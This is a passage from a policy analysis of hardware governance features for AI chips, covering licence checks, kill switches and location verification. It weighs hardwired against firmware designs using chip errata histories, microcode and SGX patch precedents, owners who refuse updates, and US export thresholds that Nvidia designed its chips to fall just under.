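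This reply works better against the security argument than against the trade argument. Thieves who stole Nvidia's signing key could already make malicious firmware look genuine, so a firmware licence check would not create that danger. It would, however, add new code that might contain flaws and give smugglers a reason to attack the firmware. For a foreign customer, the reply could increase distrust. If Nvidia can already change how its chips behave, Beijing's suspicion is about what Nvidia might do later, and denying that today's chips contain a kill switch cannot settle that. Keeping governance features out would not remove Nvidia's ability to change the chips. To do that, Nvidia would have to let owners install their own firmware, which its statement does not offer.

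Supporters also point out that the Chip Security Act explicitly does not require a kill switch. This makes Nvidia's statement a much weaker objection to the Act, because a location check leaves the chip running. But the disclaimer will not reassure people who see tracking as a first step. Foster's planned licensing bill would go further, and a chip that needs a licence to run is close to what Nvidia warned against.

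On feasibility, supporters cite Foster's account of Nvidia's private view, which the company has not confirmed. Foster cosponsors the Act, so he has an interest in the claim. Newsroom America reports that he also did not ask Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't using such tools voluntarily. The technical point has independent support from experts whom Reuters interviewed in 2025. They agreed with Foster that tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". This evidence makes it hard to defend calling the check "infeasible", but it doesn't show that the check would be secure or acceptable to customers.

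Nvidia's policy has also changed. In its August 2025 statement it accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", and its location software at first fitted that description. The company now requires some foreign cloud providers to use the software, so it apparently thinks those customers will tolerate tracking. It has made no similar change on kill switches.

### Where each objection applies

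Nvidia's statement calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The word "permanent" applies only to controls built into silicon, and the same statement praises timely patching. Its parking-brake comparison works better as an objection to firmware, because whoever controls the updates can change when the brake comes on. The table sorts the main objections by whether they apply to hardwired or firmware controls.

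| Objection | Bears harder on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the feature would be permanent | Hardwired | An update can repair firmware but not circuits |
| The feature could later do more than the buyer agreed to | Updatable | A new release can add a limit or a stop |
| The technology is untested | Hardwired | A firmware trial can start small and change, while silicon commits a whole generation of chips |
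| Simpler measures might be enough | Hardwired | It has to justify its extra cost and delay over firmware |
| Owners will defeat it | Updatable | It depends on a few parts that an owner with physical access can attack |
| Foreign buyers will distrust it | Both | They may fear a change in firmware, and they cannot remove a feature in silicon |
| It misses customers who rent chips remotely | Both | The chip's location and workload do not identify the customer |

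The objection about permanence applies to hardwired features, and the one about later changes applies to updatable features. An opponent who cares mainly about one of these dangers might therefore accept a design that avoids it. Someone who considers both dangers unacceptable has a consistent reason to reject both kinds of feature.

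## What it costs when fixed silicon is wrong

Nobody can patch a hardwired governance feature, so the case for hardwiring depends partly on how likely the feature is to contain a mistake. Most chip designs need at least one correction before they go on sale, and processors that pass all their tests still reach customers with defects.

### How often chips contain errors

Engineers call the first manufactured version of a design "first silicon", and it succeeds if it can go into production without a respin. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) summarises a survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group. Only 5% of the 320 respondents working on chips with fixed circuits reported first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. Participation was especially strong among teams designing processors and AI accelerators.

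The rate had been about 30% for two decades before it fell to 24% in 2022, Siemens reported at the time. Survey participants were recruited differently starting in 2024, so some of the drop since 2022 may come from asking different people. Siemens sells software for finding design errors, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. Harry Foster, its chief verification scientist, cautions that the survey doesn't establish why the rate fell.

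These respins happen before production, when the company can still correct the design without a recall. Fixing a faulty licence check at this stage would add little cost to a chip that needed a respin anyway. The survey shows that first attempts usually contain errors, but not how many errors remain in the chips that customers buy.

In *RemembERR*, Solt, Jattke and Razavi (2022) compiled every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors between 2008 and 2022. After removing duplicates from the 2,563 entries in the makers' documents, they had 1,128 different errors. They found that Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its 743 errors, and AMD suggested none for 28.1% of its 385. Together that is about 375 errors, or a third of the total.

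Many of these errors are hard to find because they need an unusual combination of events. About half appear only when two or more different kinds of trigger coincide, and some persisted through 11 generations of processors. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on faster ways to test processors, describes an AMD chip that can fail to send a debugging signal under rare internal timing conditions. It points out that tests can exercise nearly 100% of the behaviours engineers have listed for testing and still miss such errors.

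Errata also keep appearing for years. AMD (2025) first published its guide to one family of processors in December 2022, then added 15 errata in May 2023 and another 23 in November 2025. If an AI chip stays in service for about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, some of its errors might be found only around the time it is taken out of service.

Other defects take years to have any effect. Techzine's *Chip errata* reports that cores in AMD's EPYC Rome server processors can hang after about 1,044 days without a restart. This is similar to the hypothetical flexHEG fault in which a clock runs out of digits. The operating system NetBSD avoids the hang by turning off a power-saving mode. Because this can slow the processor, NetBSD does it only after 1,000 days, according to its *History log of /src/sys/arch/x86/x86/errata.c* (2023).

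A governance feature would be much smaller than a whole processor, so it should contain fewer errors. Intel's 1995 list for its Pentium processor had 21 errata, and the chip had 3.1 million transistors. At the same rate, one of Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks would contain

40,000 ÷ 3,100,000 × 21 ≈ 0.27 errors,

which is roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one. This is a crude estimate, because errors tend to cluster in complicated circuits and most of them are minor. Design tools have also improved since 1995. But a small circuit can still contain a very expensive mistake. The Pentium's most famous error was in a table with room for about 4,900 transistors, about an eighth of the size of Petrie's block.

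### The price of a respin

A respin means paying for new masks for the layers that change, as well as for engineering and testing. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a full mask set at more than $1 million for 28-nanometre manufacturing, more than $10 million for 7-nanometre and up to about $40 million for 3-nanometre (smaller numbers mean newer technology). Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025) also puts the cost at 3 nanometres in the tens of millions of dollars.

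Some respins change only the metal wiring in a chip's upper layers, so they can reuse the other masks. A commenter on SemiAnalysis says these are cheaper and quicker, partly because factories often keep half-finished wafers in reserve. Changing the deeper layers of an advanced chip, the commenter says, costs nearly as much as a new mask set. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that correcting a mistake in mask ROM might sometimes cost less than correcting one in logic gates, since ROM contents can be stored in the metal layers, as they are in OpenTitan.

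Estimates of the delay are less precise. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*, an executive at the design-software company Ansys says a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers. A respin should be faster because it reuses most of the design, but the factory still has to make the wafers. SemiAnalysis says this takes a long time at 3 nanometres because it involves so many steps. A leading-edge respin therefore probably takes at least several months, and a difficult one could take a year or more. Siemens warns that a single respin can wipe out an entire product cycle.

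### The Pentium division error

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster way to divide numbers. The chip used a table of 2,048 entries to work out two binary digits of the answer at each step. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0, and the method could not recover from a mistake that large.

The chip reached a bad entry in about one in 9 billion random divisions. The answer was then usually wrong in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, and at worst in the fourth. Intel blamed a computer script that left out some of the entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a microscope study of the circuit, instead traces the fault to a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. That mistake left out 16 entries, 11 of which had no effect.

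Intel found the error in its own tests in May 1994 and corrected the design without telling customers. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong answers in his research on prime numbers. When the story became public in November, Intel offered replacements only to customers who could convince its engineers that they needed the accuracy.

Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years, while IBM thought some customers might encounter it every few days. IBM made a competing processor, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. Eight days later, Intel (1994) offered a free replacement to any owner who asked, at any time in the computer's life, and apologised for a policy that had "seemed arrogant and uncaring" to some people.

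Intel's 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), this covered both replacements and unsold faulty chips. Analysts had estimated totals from $150 million to $800 million, depending on how many owners would ask for a new chip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip*. The article added that the largest cost might be lost sales, because Intel would have to give away chips it could otherwise sell for $500 to $1,000 each.

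Intel could not correct the Pentium with new microcode because the microcode was also in ROM. Intel could partly patch the microcode in its next processor, the Pentium Pro. In the corrected Pentium table, Intel put a 2 in every unused entry, which removed the irregular boundary where the mistake had been and made the circuit about a third smaller.

*Intel's $475 million error* concludes that replacing the chips was a huge expense for little benefit, since Nicely was apparently the only person to notice the error in real work. But anyone could reproduce it by dividing the right pair of numbers, so Intel had difficulty persuading customers that it didn't matter. A licence check that sometimes rejected valid licences could cause a similar loss of trust, even if the fault rarely stopped anyone's work.

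### Cougar Point

Intel responded much faster to a defect in Cougar Point, a support chip that connects a computer's processor to its disk drives and other parts. Computers using it went on sale on 9 January 2011. On 31 January, Intel announced that it had found a design error during continuing quality tests.

*The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Lal Shimpi, 2011) traced the error to one transistor in the clock circuit for four of the chip's six disk connections. These connections could get worse over time, so a computer might pass its initial tests and have trouble with its drives later. Intel expected this to affect about 5% of systems over three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Identifies Cougar Point Chipset Error, Halts Shipments*.

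Intel stopped shipments and began making a corrected version. *Intel finds design error in chip* (Clarke, 2011) reported a possible cost of $700 million. SlashGear's *Intel Design Error Scuppers Sandy Bridge Chipset* (2011) reported that Intel also expected to lose $300 million in first-quarter revenue and to return to full production only in April. Full recovery from an error in one transistor took more than two months, even though Intel responded promptly and the chip used an older manufacturing process.

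After discussions with computer makers, Intel (2011) resumed shipping some of the faulty chips for machines that did not use the affected connections. It had earlier sold early 386 processors that made mistakes in 32-bit multiplication with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY". A maker can limit its losses this way when customers can avoid using the faulty part of the chip, but this would be harder with a licence check because every computation depends on it.

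### Security checks that failed

The Clipper chip was a close precedent for a hardwired governance feature, because part of it served the government instead of the owner. The US government announced it in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while keeping them accessible to investigators. Each chip sent a field of data that let officials with legal authority recover the call's encryption key. The receiving chip was supposed to decrypt a call only if it came with a valid field.

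In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the code for checking this field was too short to be secure. A user could encrypt with the chip while preventing officials from recovering the key. The check was built into a tamper-resistant chip, so the government could not correct the units already in use. The National Security Agency, which had designed the system, argued that the weakness mattered little in practice. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the programme was defunct by 1996, before a corrected chip could come into wide use.

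In April 2018, independent researchers disclosed a flaw in the read-only start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. The code didn't properly check the length of some incoming data, so someone with physical access to a console could run unapproved software on it. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switch consoles by the end of March.

Nvidia could make small corrections to this code by setting fuses in the factory, much as OpenTitan proposes, but not after sale. Consoles with a factory correction appeared later in 2018 and a revised processor followed in 2019, but the older consoles kept the flaw.

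Apple had a similar problem on a larger scale. In September 2019, a researcher using the name axi0mX disclosed a memory-handling error in the start-up ROM of seven generations of Apple chips. The error affected iPhones from the 4S, released in 2011, to the iPhone 8 and iPhone X of 2017. Apple could not replace the ROM in those phones. Its 2018 iPhones had a newer chip without the flaw, but Apple kept selling the iPhone 8 until 2020.

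Apple could tolerate this partly because exploiting the flaw required physical access to a phone and the effects ended when the phone restarted, so most owners faced little danger from strangers. These limits would protect a governance feature much less, because an owner trying to evade it already has physical access to the chip and could repeat the attack after every restart.

### A faulty check in 500,000 accelerators

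Suppose a chipmaker sells 500,000 AI accelerators at $30,000 each and then discovers that the licence check in their circuits is faulty. The hardware affected is worth

500,000 × $30,000 = $15 billion.

New masks for a respin, at $40 million, would cost less than 0.3% of the $15 billion sale price of the chips already sold. Replacing those chips would cost the maker less than $15 billion if it could build each new one for much less than the sale price. At an illustrative $6,000 each, the replacements would cost $3 billion. But if factories were already running at full capacity, the maker would have one fewer chip to sell for every free replacement, as analysts feared with the Pentium.

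The cost also depends on how soon someone finds the fault. If it were found after 10,000 sales, the affected chips would be worth only $300 million. A maker could start with a small batch and invite outsiders to attack it before selling the rest, though this would delay sales and still miss faults that take years to appear.

These figures can also help a maker decide how much to spend on prevention. If the full $15 billion is at stake, each percentage point of risk adds an expected loss of $150 million. Reducing the chance of a serious fault from 3% to 2% would be worth more than the cost of three sets of masks. The benefit is smaller if customers can tolerate the fault or the maker can find a workaround.

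### Blocking lawful work and letting everything through

A faulty check can block lawful work or let unauthorised work through. The Pentium and Cougar Point errors resemble the first kind because they harmed customers using the chips normally. The other three cases let someone evade a rule, usually without inconveniencing other users. This difference affects how quickly people find the fault and whether a recall can work.

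| | Blocks lawful work | Lets unauthorised work through |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices first | Customers, during ordinary use | Researchers or people trying to evade the rule |
| Who bears the cost | Customers and the chipmaker | The authority that relies on the rule |
| Would owners return the chips? | Usually, for a working replacement | Honest owners might, but smugglers would not |
| What helps before replacement | Larger licences, if the chip only counts too fast | Inspections and other checks outside the chip |

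A recall is a poor remedy for a check that lets everything through, because the people most likely to exploit the fault have the least reason to return their chips. Even if the maker spent the whole $15 billion on replacements, smugglers would still have their chips. The authority could refuse new sales to anyone who kept the old chips, but this would have little effect on people who cannot buy new ones legally.

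Ordinary tests are also better at finding checks that block lawful work than checks that attackers can bypass. A manufacturer can give each test chip thousands of valid licences and see whether the chip accepts them all. But the manufacturer cannot try every invalid licence, and an attacker may do something no tester considered. Finding ways to bypass a check requires people who are actively trying to defeat it.

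Designers can sometimes reduce the risk of blocking honest customers by accepting a greater risk of evasion, or the reverse. A check that allows work whenever it encounters an internal error will rarely stop an honest customer, but an attacker could try to cause that error deliberately. Redundant blocks make evasion harder but increase the risk of stopping honest customers. The maker could also include a fuse that permanently disables a faulty check, so that customers could keep using their chips. However, anyone who found a way to set the fuse could remove the rule from every chip they owned.

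### What a proof can rule out

The formal verification that Dalrymple hopes to use for a small core can also cover a circuit. For Petrie's security block, engineers might try to prove that:

- the block never works with an allowance of zero;
- the allowance never increases without a valid licence;
- a valid licence always increases the allowance by the right amount.

The first two properties prevent unauthorised work, and the third protects honest customers. A proof covers cases that are too numerous to test. A 64-bit counter, for example, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing a billion per second would take about 585 years. A proof can show that subtraction works for all of them by reasoning about how the circuit handles each bit.

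The Pentium division error shows how much the choice of testing method can matter. Random divisions would have revealed it about once in 9 billion attempts, but the faulty table had only 2,048 entries, so a program that checked each entry against the correct mathematical bounds could have found the mistake almost immediately. Intel later used formal verification extensively for its arithmetic circuits.

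But a proof would not have prevented all of these defects.

| Defect | What was wrong | Could a proof have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium | Five wrong table entries | Yes, with the correct bounds |
| Cougar Point | A transistor whose circuit degraded | No, a proof of the logic assumes that transistors work |
| Clipper | A check that was too short | Only if the specification required strong resistance to forgery |
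| Tegra X1 | A missing length check | Yes, if the proof covered that part of the start-up code |
| Apple phones | A memory-handling error | Yes, on the same condition |

The Clipper case is the most worrying for governance features because the design itself was too weak, so a proof that the chip followed it would not have exposed the problem. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* lists incorrect and incomplete specifications among the common causes of faults in chips. For a licence check, engineers can reduce this risk by publishing the specification and paying outsiders to attack it before manufacture.

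Proofs can also contain mistakes. Robert Colwell, who designed the Pentium Pro, has claimed that engineers shrank the Pentium's table because of a faulty proof, and that testers trusted the proof too much to test the change properly. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this, since the earlier processor that the table supposedly came from had no such table. Still, the risk he describes is a good reason to keep testing circuits after proving them correct.

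The proof may also cover only part of the chip. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that even when a circuit is correct and passes its formal checks, the finished product can fail when its parts interact. For example, a licence check might be flawless, but a power-saving mode elsewhere on the chip could erase its allowance. The signature circuit is also much harder to verify than the counter, because it multiplies very large numbers, which automatic proof tools handle poorly.

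Formal verification is most convincing for a small counter or a short piece of start-up code with few connections to the rest of the chip. It could substantially reduce the chance of a logical mistake in either, but it would do little to rule out failures from wear or deliberate physical interference. Engineers would have to test for those on real chips, including chips that had been running for a long time.

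## Whether patches after sale can restore a broken protection

Intel and AMD suggested some workaround for about two-thirds of the processor errors that Solt and colleagues compiled. They can deliver some of these workarounds after sale as microcode patches. Such patches have dealt fairly well with accidental faults, though sometimes with serious drawbacks. They are less promising for a rule that binds the chip's owner, because the owner may not want the patch.

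### How a microcode patch works

A processor decodes its most common instructions, such as simple arithmetic, in fixed circuits. For rarer or more complicated instructions, it looks up the internal steps in a microcode ROM. In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019) worked out how AMD patched this ROM in processors it released between 2003 and 2013. The chip leaves the ROM unchanged, copies the new steps into a small writable memory, and stores the ROM addresses that need correcting in match registers. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it jumps to the patch, which might check an instruction's inputs and then return control to the ROM.

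These chips have eight match registers, so a patch can intervene at only eight places, while OpenTitan's proposal for security blocks allows 32 or more. Patch memory is also small. Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues (2018) found in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* that the patch memory of one AMD design holds 32 groups of three steps, less than 1% of the 3,840 groups in the ROM. Writable memory takes up more of the chip than ROM does, so those 32 groups occupy about as much area as 256 groups of ROM.

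A patch cannot rewrite a chip's fixed circuits, although it can sometimes turn off a defective part. The checks a patch adds can slow the processor. The update mechanism may also be faulty, as it was in AMD's K7 of 1999, the company's first processor with updatable microcode.

The patch memory loses its contents at every reset, so the computer has to reload the patch each time it starts. Intel prefers the patch to be in the BIOS, the start-up firmware on the computer's main board, so that the processor can load it before running anything else. The operating system can load a newer patch soon afterwards, or while programs are running if a restart would cause problems. On the AMD chips, loading takes around 5,000 clock cycles, or a few millionths of a second. Getting the patch to the computer takes far longer, because the computer's maker has to build it into a new BIOS, which the owner then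 has to install. Yu, Petkov and Raj note in *The Linux Microcode Loader* that Linux can deliver patches to machines whose makers no longer support them.

Recent chips accept only patches that the maker has signed (AMD had to repair a flaw in that check in 2025). But the owner controls the BIOS and the operating system, so they can stop loading a patch they dislike, and the processor will start next time without it. The maker could design the chip not to work without an update. Newer processors come close to this by accident, since coreboot's *Microcode updates* says they can hardly start on the microcode in their ROM. Even then, the owner could keep loading the oldest version that works, unless the chip has rollback protection.

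### Repairs that crashed, slowed or came too late

Spectre, which became public in January 2018, was a family of flaws that could expose one program's data to another through a processor's predictions about what to do next. Intel's microcode added a new control over these predictions to processors already in use, but operating systems then had to use it. A firmware governance feature would also require adding a function to a chip after sale.

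Intel first released the microcode on 8 January and warned three days later that some computers were restarting unexpectedly. On 22 January it said it had found the cause for two processor generations and told computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the patches, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Says to Stop Applying Problematic Spectre, Meltdown Patch*. Security Boulevard's *More OEMs Pull Spectre Patches As Intel Confirms Reboot Issues* (2018) reported that HP and Dell had withdrawn their BIOS updates. HotHardware's *Intel Identifies Spectre And Meltdown Patch Reboot Bug Root Cause* reported that newer generations were restarting too.

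Nestor (2018) wrote in *Intel Identifies Cause of Reboot Issue* that Intel recommended going back to the previous year's microcode. This stopped the restarts but also removed the new Spectre protection. Customers could go back only because their computers could still load the older version. Strict rollback protection would have left them with unstable machines until Intel finished a corrected release. Some of Intel's oldest processors received no Spectre update.

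AMD's December 2007 patch for its new Phenom and Barcelona processors worked, but it made them much slower. The processors had a fault in the translation lookaside buffer, a small table that helps the processor find data in memory. The fault could freeze a computer or silently corrupt data. *AMD Phenom, Barcelona Chips Hit by Lock-up Bug* (Hachman, 2007) reports that AMD planned a corrected version of the chips and meanwhile asked board makers to distribute the patch as a BIOS update. AnandTech's *The "TLB Bug" Explained* explains that the patch stopped the processor from looking in its cache for the table's entries, so it had to make extra requests to memory.

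AMD expected the repair to reduce performance by about 10%. The review site The Tech Report measured an average loss of 13.9%, with losses of between about 5% and 50% in particular applications, according to TechPowerUp's *Phenom BIOS Fix Causes 14% Performance Hit* (2007). Legit Reviews' *AMD Phenom TLB Patch Benchmarked and Explained* reported that AMD's own tuning program could turn the repair off, and advised owners who wanted the speed back to do so because few would ever encounter the fault. Someone evading a licence check has a much stronger reason to refuse a repair than these ordinary customers did, since it could stop them from using the chip altogether.

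The fault in Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors was partly in the microcode, which could request too high a voltage. Intel found that high voltage and heat were ageing a clock circuit until programs crashed. The company recommended safer settings in May 2024 and released new microcode in June, August and September. Notebookcheck later reported another update for computers left running for days or weeks under light load.

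These patches barely slowed the processors. Intel's tests of the September version found differences no larger than those between repeated runs of the same program. But the patches could only prevent further damage. Existing damage was irreversible, according to Windows Central's *Intel's 13th and 14th Gen CPU instability damage is irreversible*, so Intel extended its warranty and sent owners of unstable chips to customer support, but did not plan a full recall.

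A repaired licence check would have the same limit. It could stop further unlicensed work but could not undo the training of a model finished before the patch arrived. If the flaw had exposed a secret key, correcting the code would not make the key secret again. The chip would need a new key that the attacker could not work out from the old one.

### Intel's recovery procedure for secure enclaves

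Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) include a way to replace such keys. SGX lets a processor run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. A company can therefore send sensitive data to a rented computer after checking a signed statement from its processor. This check, a form of attestation, depends on keys inside the chip.

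On 14 August 2018, researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a flaw that could reveal secrets from enclaves. Intel said microcode it had released earlier that year, together with updates to other software, addressed the problem, eWEEK reported. However, an attacker who had already extracted an attestation key could have gone on using it to vouch for a false enclave. Ittai Anati, an Intel engineer, had described the procedure for this situation in the talk *TEE* (2016):

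1. Intel raises the security version number of the repaired firmware.
2. The processor puts its root key through a one-way function to derive new keys for that version.
3. The processor registers a new attestation key with Intel's server.
4. Remote parties read the version number in the processor's signed statements and can refuse a machine that lacks the repair.

Suppose an attacker has extracted the keys for version 5. The repaired firmware, version 6, can still derive the version 5 keys, which it needs to decrypt data stored before the update. But nobody can derive the version 6 keys from the version 5 keys, and version 5 firmware cannot request the version 6 keys. In the 2018 recovery, Intel raised the version number and stopped accepting the old group of attestation keys, according to the security company Anjuna. It advised customers to re-encrypt their stored data with the new keys.

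This protection would fail if an attacker obtained the root key, from which all the other keys come. Anati also acknowledged that nobody can repair hardware in the field, though firmware can work around many hardware faults. He concluded that a system is more robust when its maker can update more of it, which supports keeping a governance feature's fixed core small.

SGX is the closest precedent for a governance feature because outsiders who may not trust the computer's owner must be able to verify the processor. The owner of a rented computer installs an SGX update partly because customers might otherwise refuse to send it their data. A licensing authority could apply the same pressure by issuing licences only to chips that prove, with a key derived for the current version, that they have the latest repair. Neither old firmware nor someone who had stolen only the old keys could produce that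 proof.

### The difficulty of refusing late machines

A computer may lack the latest update because its owner hasn't had time to install it. Intel warns that declaring such machines out of date immediately could deny service to a large share of a company's users, so it allows a grace period. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, says this period was once at most six weeks, but grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and twelve months for the November 2024 recovery.

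Beekman, whose company Fortanix sells services based on enclaves, considers twelve months far too long. Intel treated its old and new lists of acceptable versions as equally valid during that time, and a customer relying on Intel's signature alone could not tell them apart. A cloud company could therefore leave a publicly known flaw unpatched for a year without that customer noticing. Intel addressed this in April 2025 by publishing signed numbers that show which list is newer.

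Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* still sets the default enforcement date one year after disclosure for the recoveries disclosed in May 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. A stricter customer can use the new list from the day of disclosure. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, company moderator Scott_R_Intel says Intel introduced these options to give customers more choice.

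Part of the delay comes from how repairs reach computers. Many SGX repairs have had to come in a BIOS update, so a customer who had installed the latest microcode through the operating system could still fail attestation. Intel now allows some repairs to take effect through the operating system, which should help.

The system that decides which computers to refuse can also make mistakes. Intel postponed enforcement of one group of 2022 updates to a new target date of 18 April 2023, after feedback from its partners and problems on some processors. In May 2025, its service required BIOS updates for some computers that needed only a simpler repair. The same moderator attributed this to an "implementation oversight" in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. The error affected only customers who had asked for the stricter list. A similar mistake by a licensing authority could stop lawful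 chips from working even if nothing was wrong with them or their firmware.

This procedure cannot fix some weaknesses. In 2025, researchers reported that people with physical access to the connection between processor and memory could defeat some Intel and AMD protections. Both companies exclude this kind of attack from their threat models, and firmware cannot fully prevent it, according to the security firm Hacken. A governance feature would have to withstand such attacks by the chip's own owner.

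### Owners who refuse the repair

Most owners want security patches because a flaw exposes them to attack by other people. But if the flaw lets owners escape a rule, the patch takes that ability away. A high update rate can therefore hide a failure to patch the chips that matter most, which are those whose owners want to escape the rule.

Suppose 100,000 chips have a flaw in their licence check and owners update 95% of them, which would be a good result for an ordinary security flaw. Suppose also that smugglers diverted 4,000 of the chips. If smugglers updated as often as other owners, only 200 diverted chips would still have the flaw. If they refused every update, all 4,000 would still have it, making up 80% of the 5,000 unpatched chips. The overall update rate is 95% in both cases. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with at least 10,000 chips, so 4,000 could supply up to 40% of one.

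The refusals could still help inspectors. If they picked chips at random from all 100,000, about 4% would be diverted, but if they checked only chips without the update, 80% would be. The authority would need to know which chips had updated and where the others should be. Inspectors would also have to treat fairly the owners of the 1,000 chips that lacked the update but had not been diverted. Those chips might be in offline data centres or in computers that nobody had got round to updating.

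Few published figures show how fast data centres install firmware, so it is hard to say how realistic 95% is or how long it would take to reach. Intel's one-year grace period suggests that some operators need many months, though it does not show how many. AI chips might be updated faster because Nvidia's driver delivers firmware directly to the chip, without waiting for a BIOS update from the computer maker. But an operator might postpone an update that interrupted a long training run.

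### Rollback counters, expiry and refusal of service

A rollback counter stops owners from returning to flawed firmware, but it can't make them install the update. Someone also has to turn the protection on. Responding to a reported key extraction, Intel (2024) told computer makers to check that they had enabled its version control at the end of manufacturing. Rollback counters do little harm to isolated machines unless a new release is faulty, as happened in January 2018, and the owner needs to go back to the old one.

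Expiry, such as flexHEG's three-month limit, pressures owners to update. It works even in a hidden data centre with no connection to the authority, but it also stops lawful machines whose owners miss the deadline. For example, if a computer maker took two of the three months to prepare an update, the owner would have one month to install it. If the maker never released the update, the chip would stop working permanently.

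Expiry can also fail against the owners it is meant for, because someone who has bypassed the licence check may be able to disable the expiry check too if both are in the same firmware. The expiry check is more useful in a separate fixed part of the chip that the flaw does not affect. It then limits how long the owner can benefit from the flaw, because the owner must install the repair to keep using the chip.

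Refusal of service leaves the chip running but denies it something from outside, such as a customer's data. It can target a single key. After researchers used a genuine SGX key to produce false statements, Intel revoked the key in November 2025 and asked companies that check such statements to refresh their lists of revoked keys. A company with an old list would still have accepted the key, so the companies that check must also keep their lists current.

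A smuggler who runs models in their own building may not need any outside service, so refusing service would have little effect. Refusing a licence that the chip needs in order to run would be much more effective, but it would also expose isolated lawful machines to the same danger as expiry.

| Remedy | Effect on an owner who never updates | Harm to an isolated lawful machine | Harm to a neglected lawful machine |
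|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback counter | None | Little, unless a new release is faulty | None until someone updates it |
| Expiry | The chip stops, if the expiry check still works | It stops unless someone brings in updates by hand | It stops until someone updates it |
| Refusal of an outside service | The owner loses the service, but the chip keeps running | Little, if it doesn't use the service | It loses the service until someone updates it |
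| Refusal of a new licence | The chip stops when its allowance runs out, if the licence check still works | It stops unless someone carries in proof of the update and a new licence | It stops until someone updates it |

A licensing authority could reduce the harm by giving different owners different deadlines. Intel's older attestation service gave everyone the same grace period, and Intel found that some software companies wanted a longer one, some a shorter one and some none. Intel's newer tools let each company set its own rule, based on whether a machine is up to date, the date of its last accepted update and the flaws that remain. An authority might likewise give a year to an isolated laboratory that inspectors had visited, and a month to an owner it knew nothing about.

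Old chips are a harder problem because makers eventually stop supporting them. Intel says it may not assess whether new flaws affect processors that have reached the end of their servicing life. A chip that needs regular updates to keep running stops working when support ends, even if it could otherwise do useful work for years. The maker could avoid this with a final release that never expires, but smugglers would want that release too. It would have to specify the individual chips that may use it, as Petrie's licences do, and leave out any that the authority believes someone has diverted.

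## Whether numeric limits fixed in a chip can keep up with changing thresholds

A governance feature that works as designed can still become useless because the number it enforces goes out of date. This is mainly a problem for hardwired caps on speed, link bandwidth or cluster size. US export rules are the best record of how fast such numbers change. Officials have rewritten the rules repeatedly since 2022, and Nvidia has built products just below their thresholds.

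### Export limits from 2022 to 2026

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted chips that had both a speed score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The speed score, which later rules call total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use short and long numbers on one scale. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had 600-gigabyte-per-second links, so exporting it to China required a licence.

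Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's links cut from 900 to 400. Both chips kept their full speed on typical AI calculations and stayed legal to export because their links were below the threshold speed. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* reports that BIS, the export-control agency, judged that the chips with slower links offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

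In October 2023, officials moved to block chips that fell just under the existing limits and to make companies report shipments of some others, according to Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the link condition. The main restriction now applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

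The A800 and H800 now needed licences, and Nvidia designed the H20 for the new limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

296 × 8 = 2,368.

Dividing by an area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, so the H20 was just under the lower tier's limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The same calculation for the H200, the best chip of that generation, gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is 6.7 times the H20's figure. This is consistent with the estimate in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the H20 is about a sixth as powerful.

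TPP leaves out memory, however, and the H20's memory was faster than the original H100's, which helps a language model produce answers quickly. In April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made link bandwidth a criterion again, 18 months after the rule had dropped it. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July, officials said they would grant licences after all.

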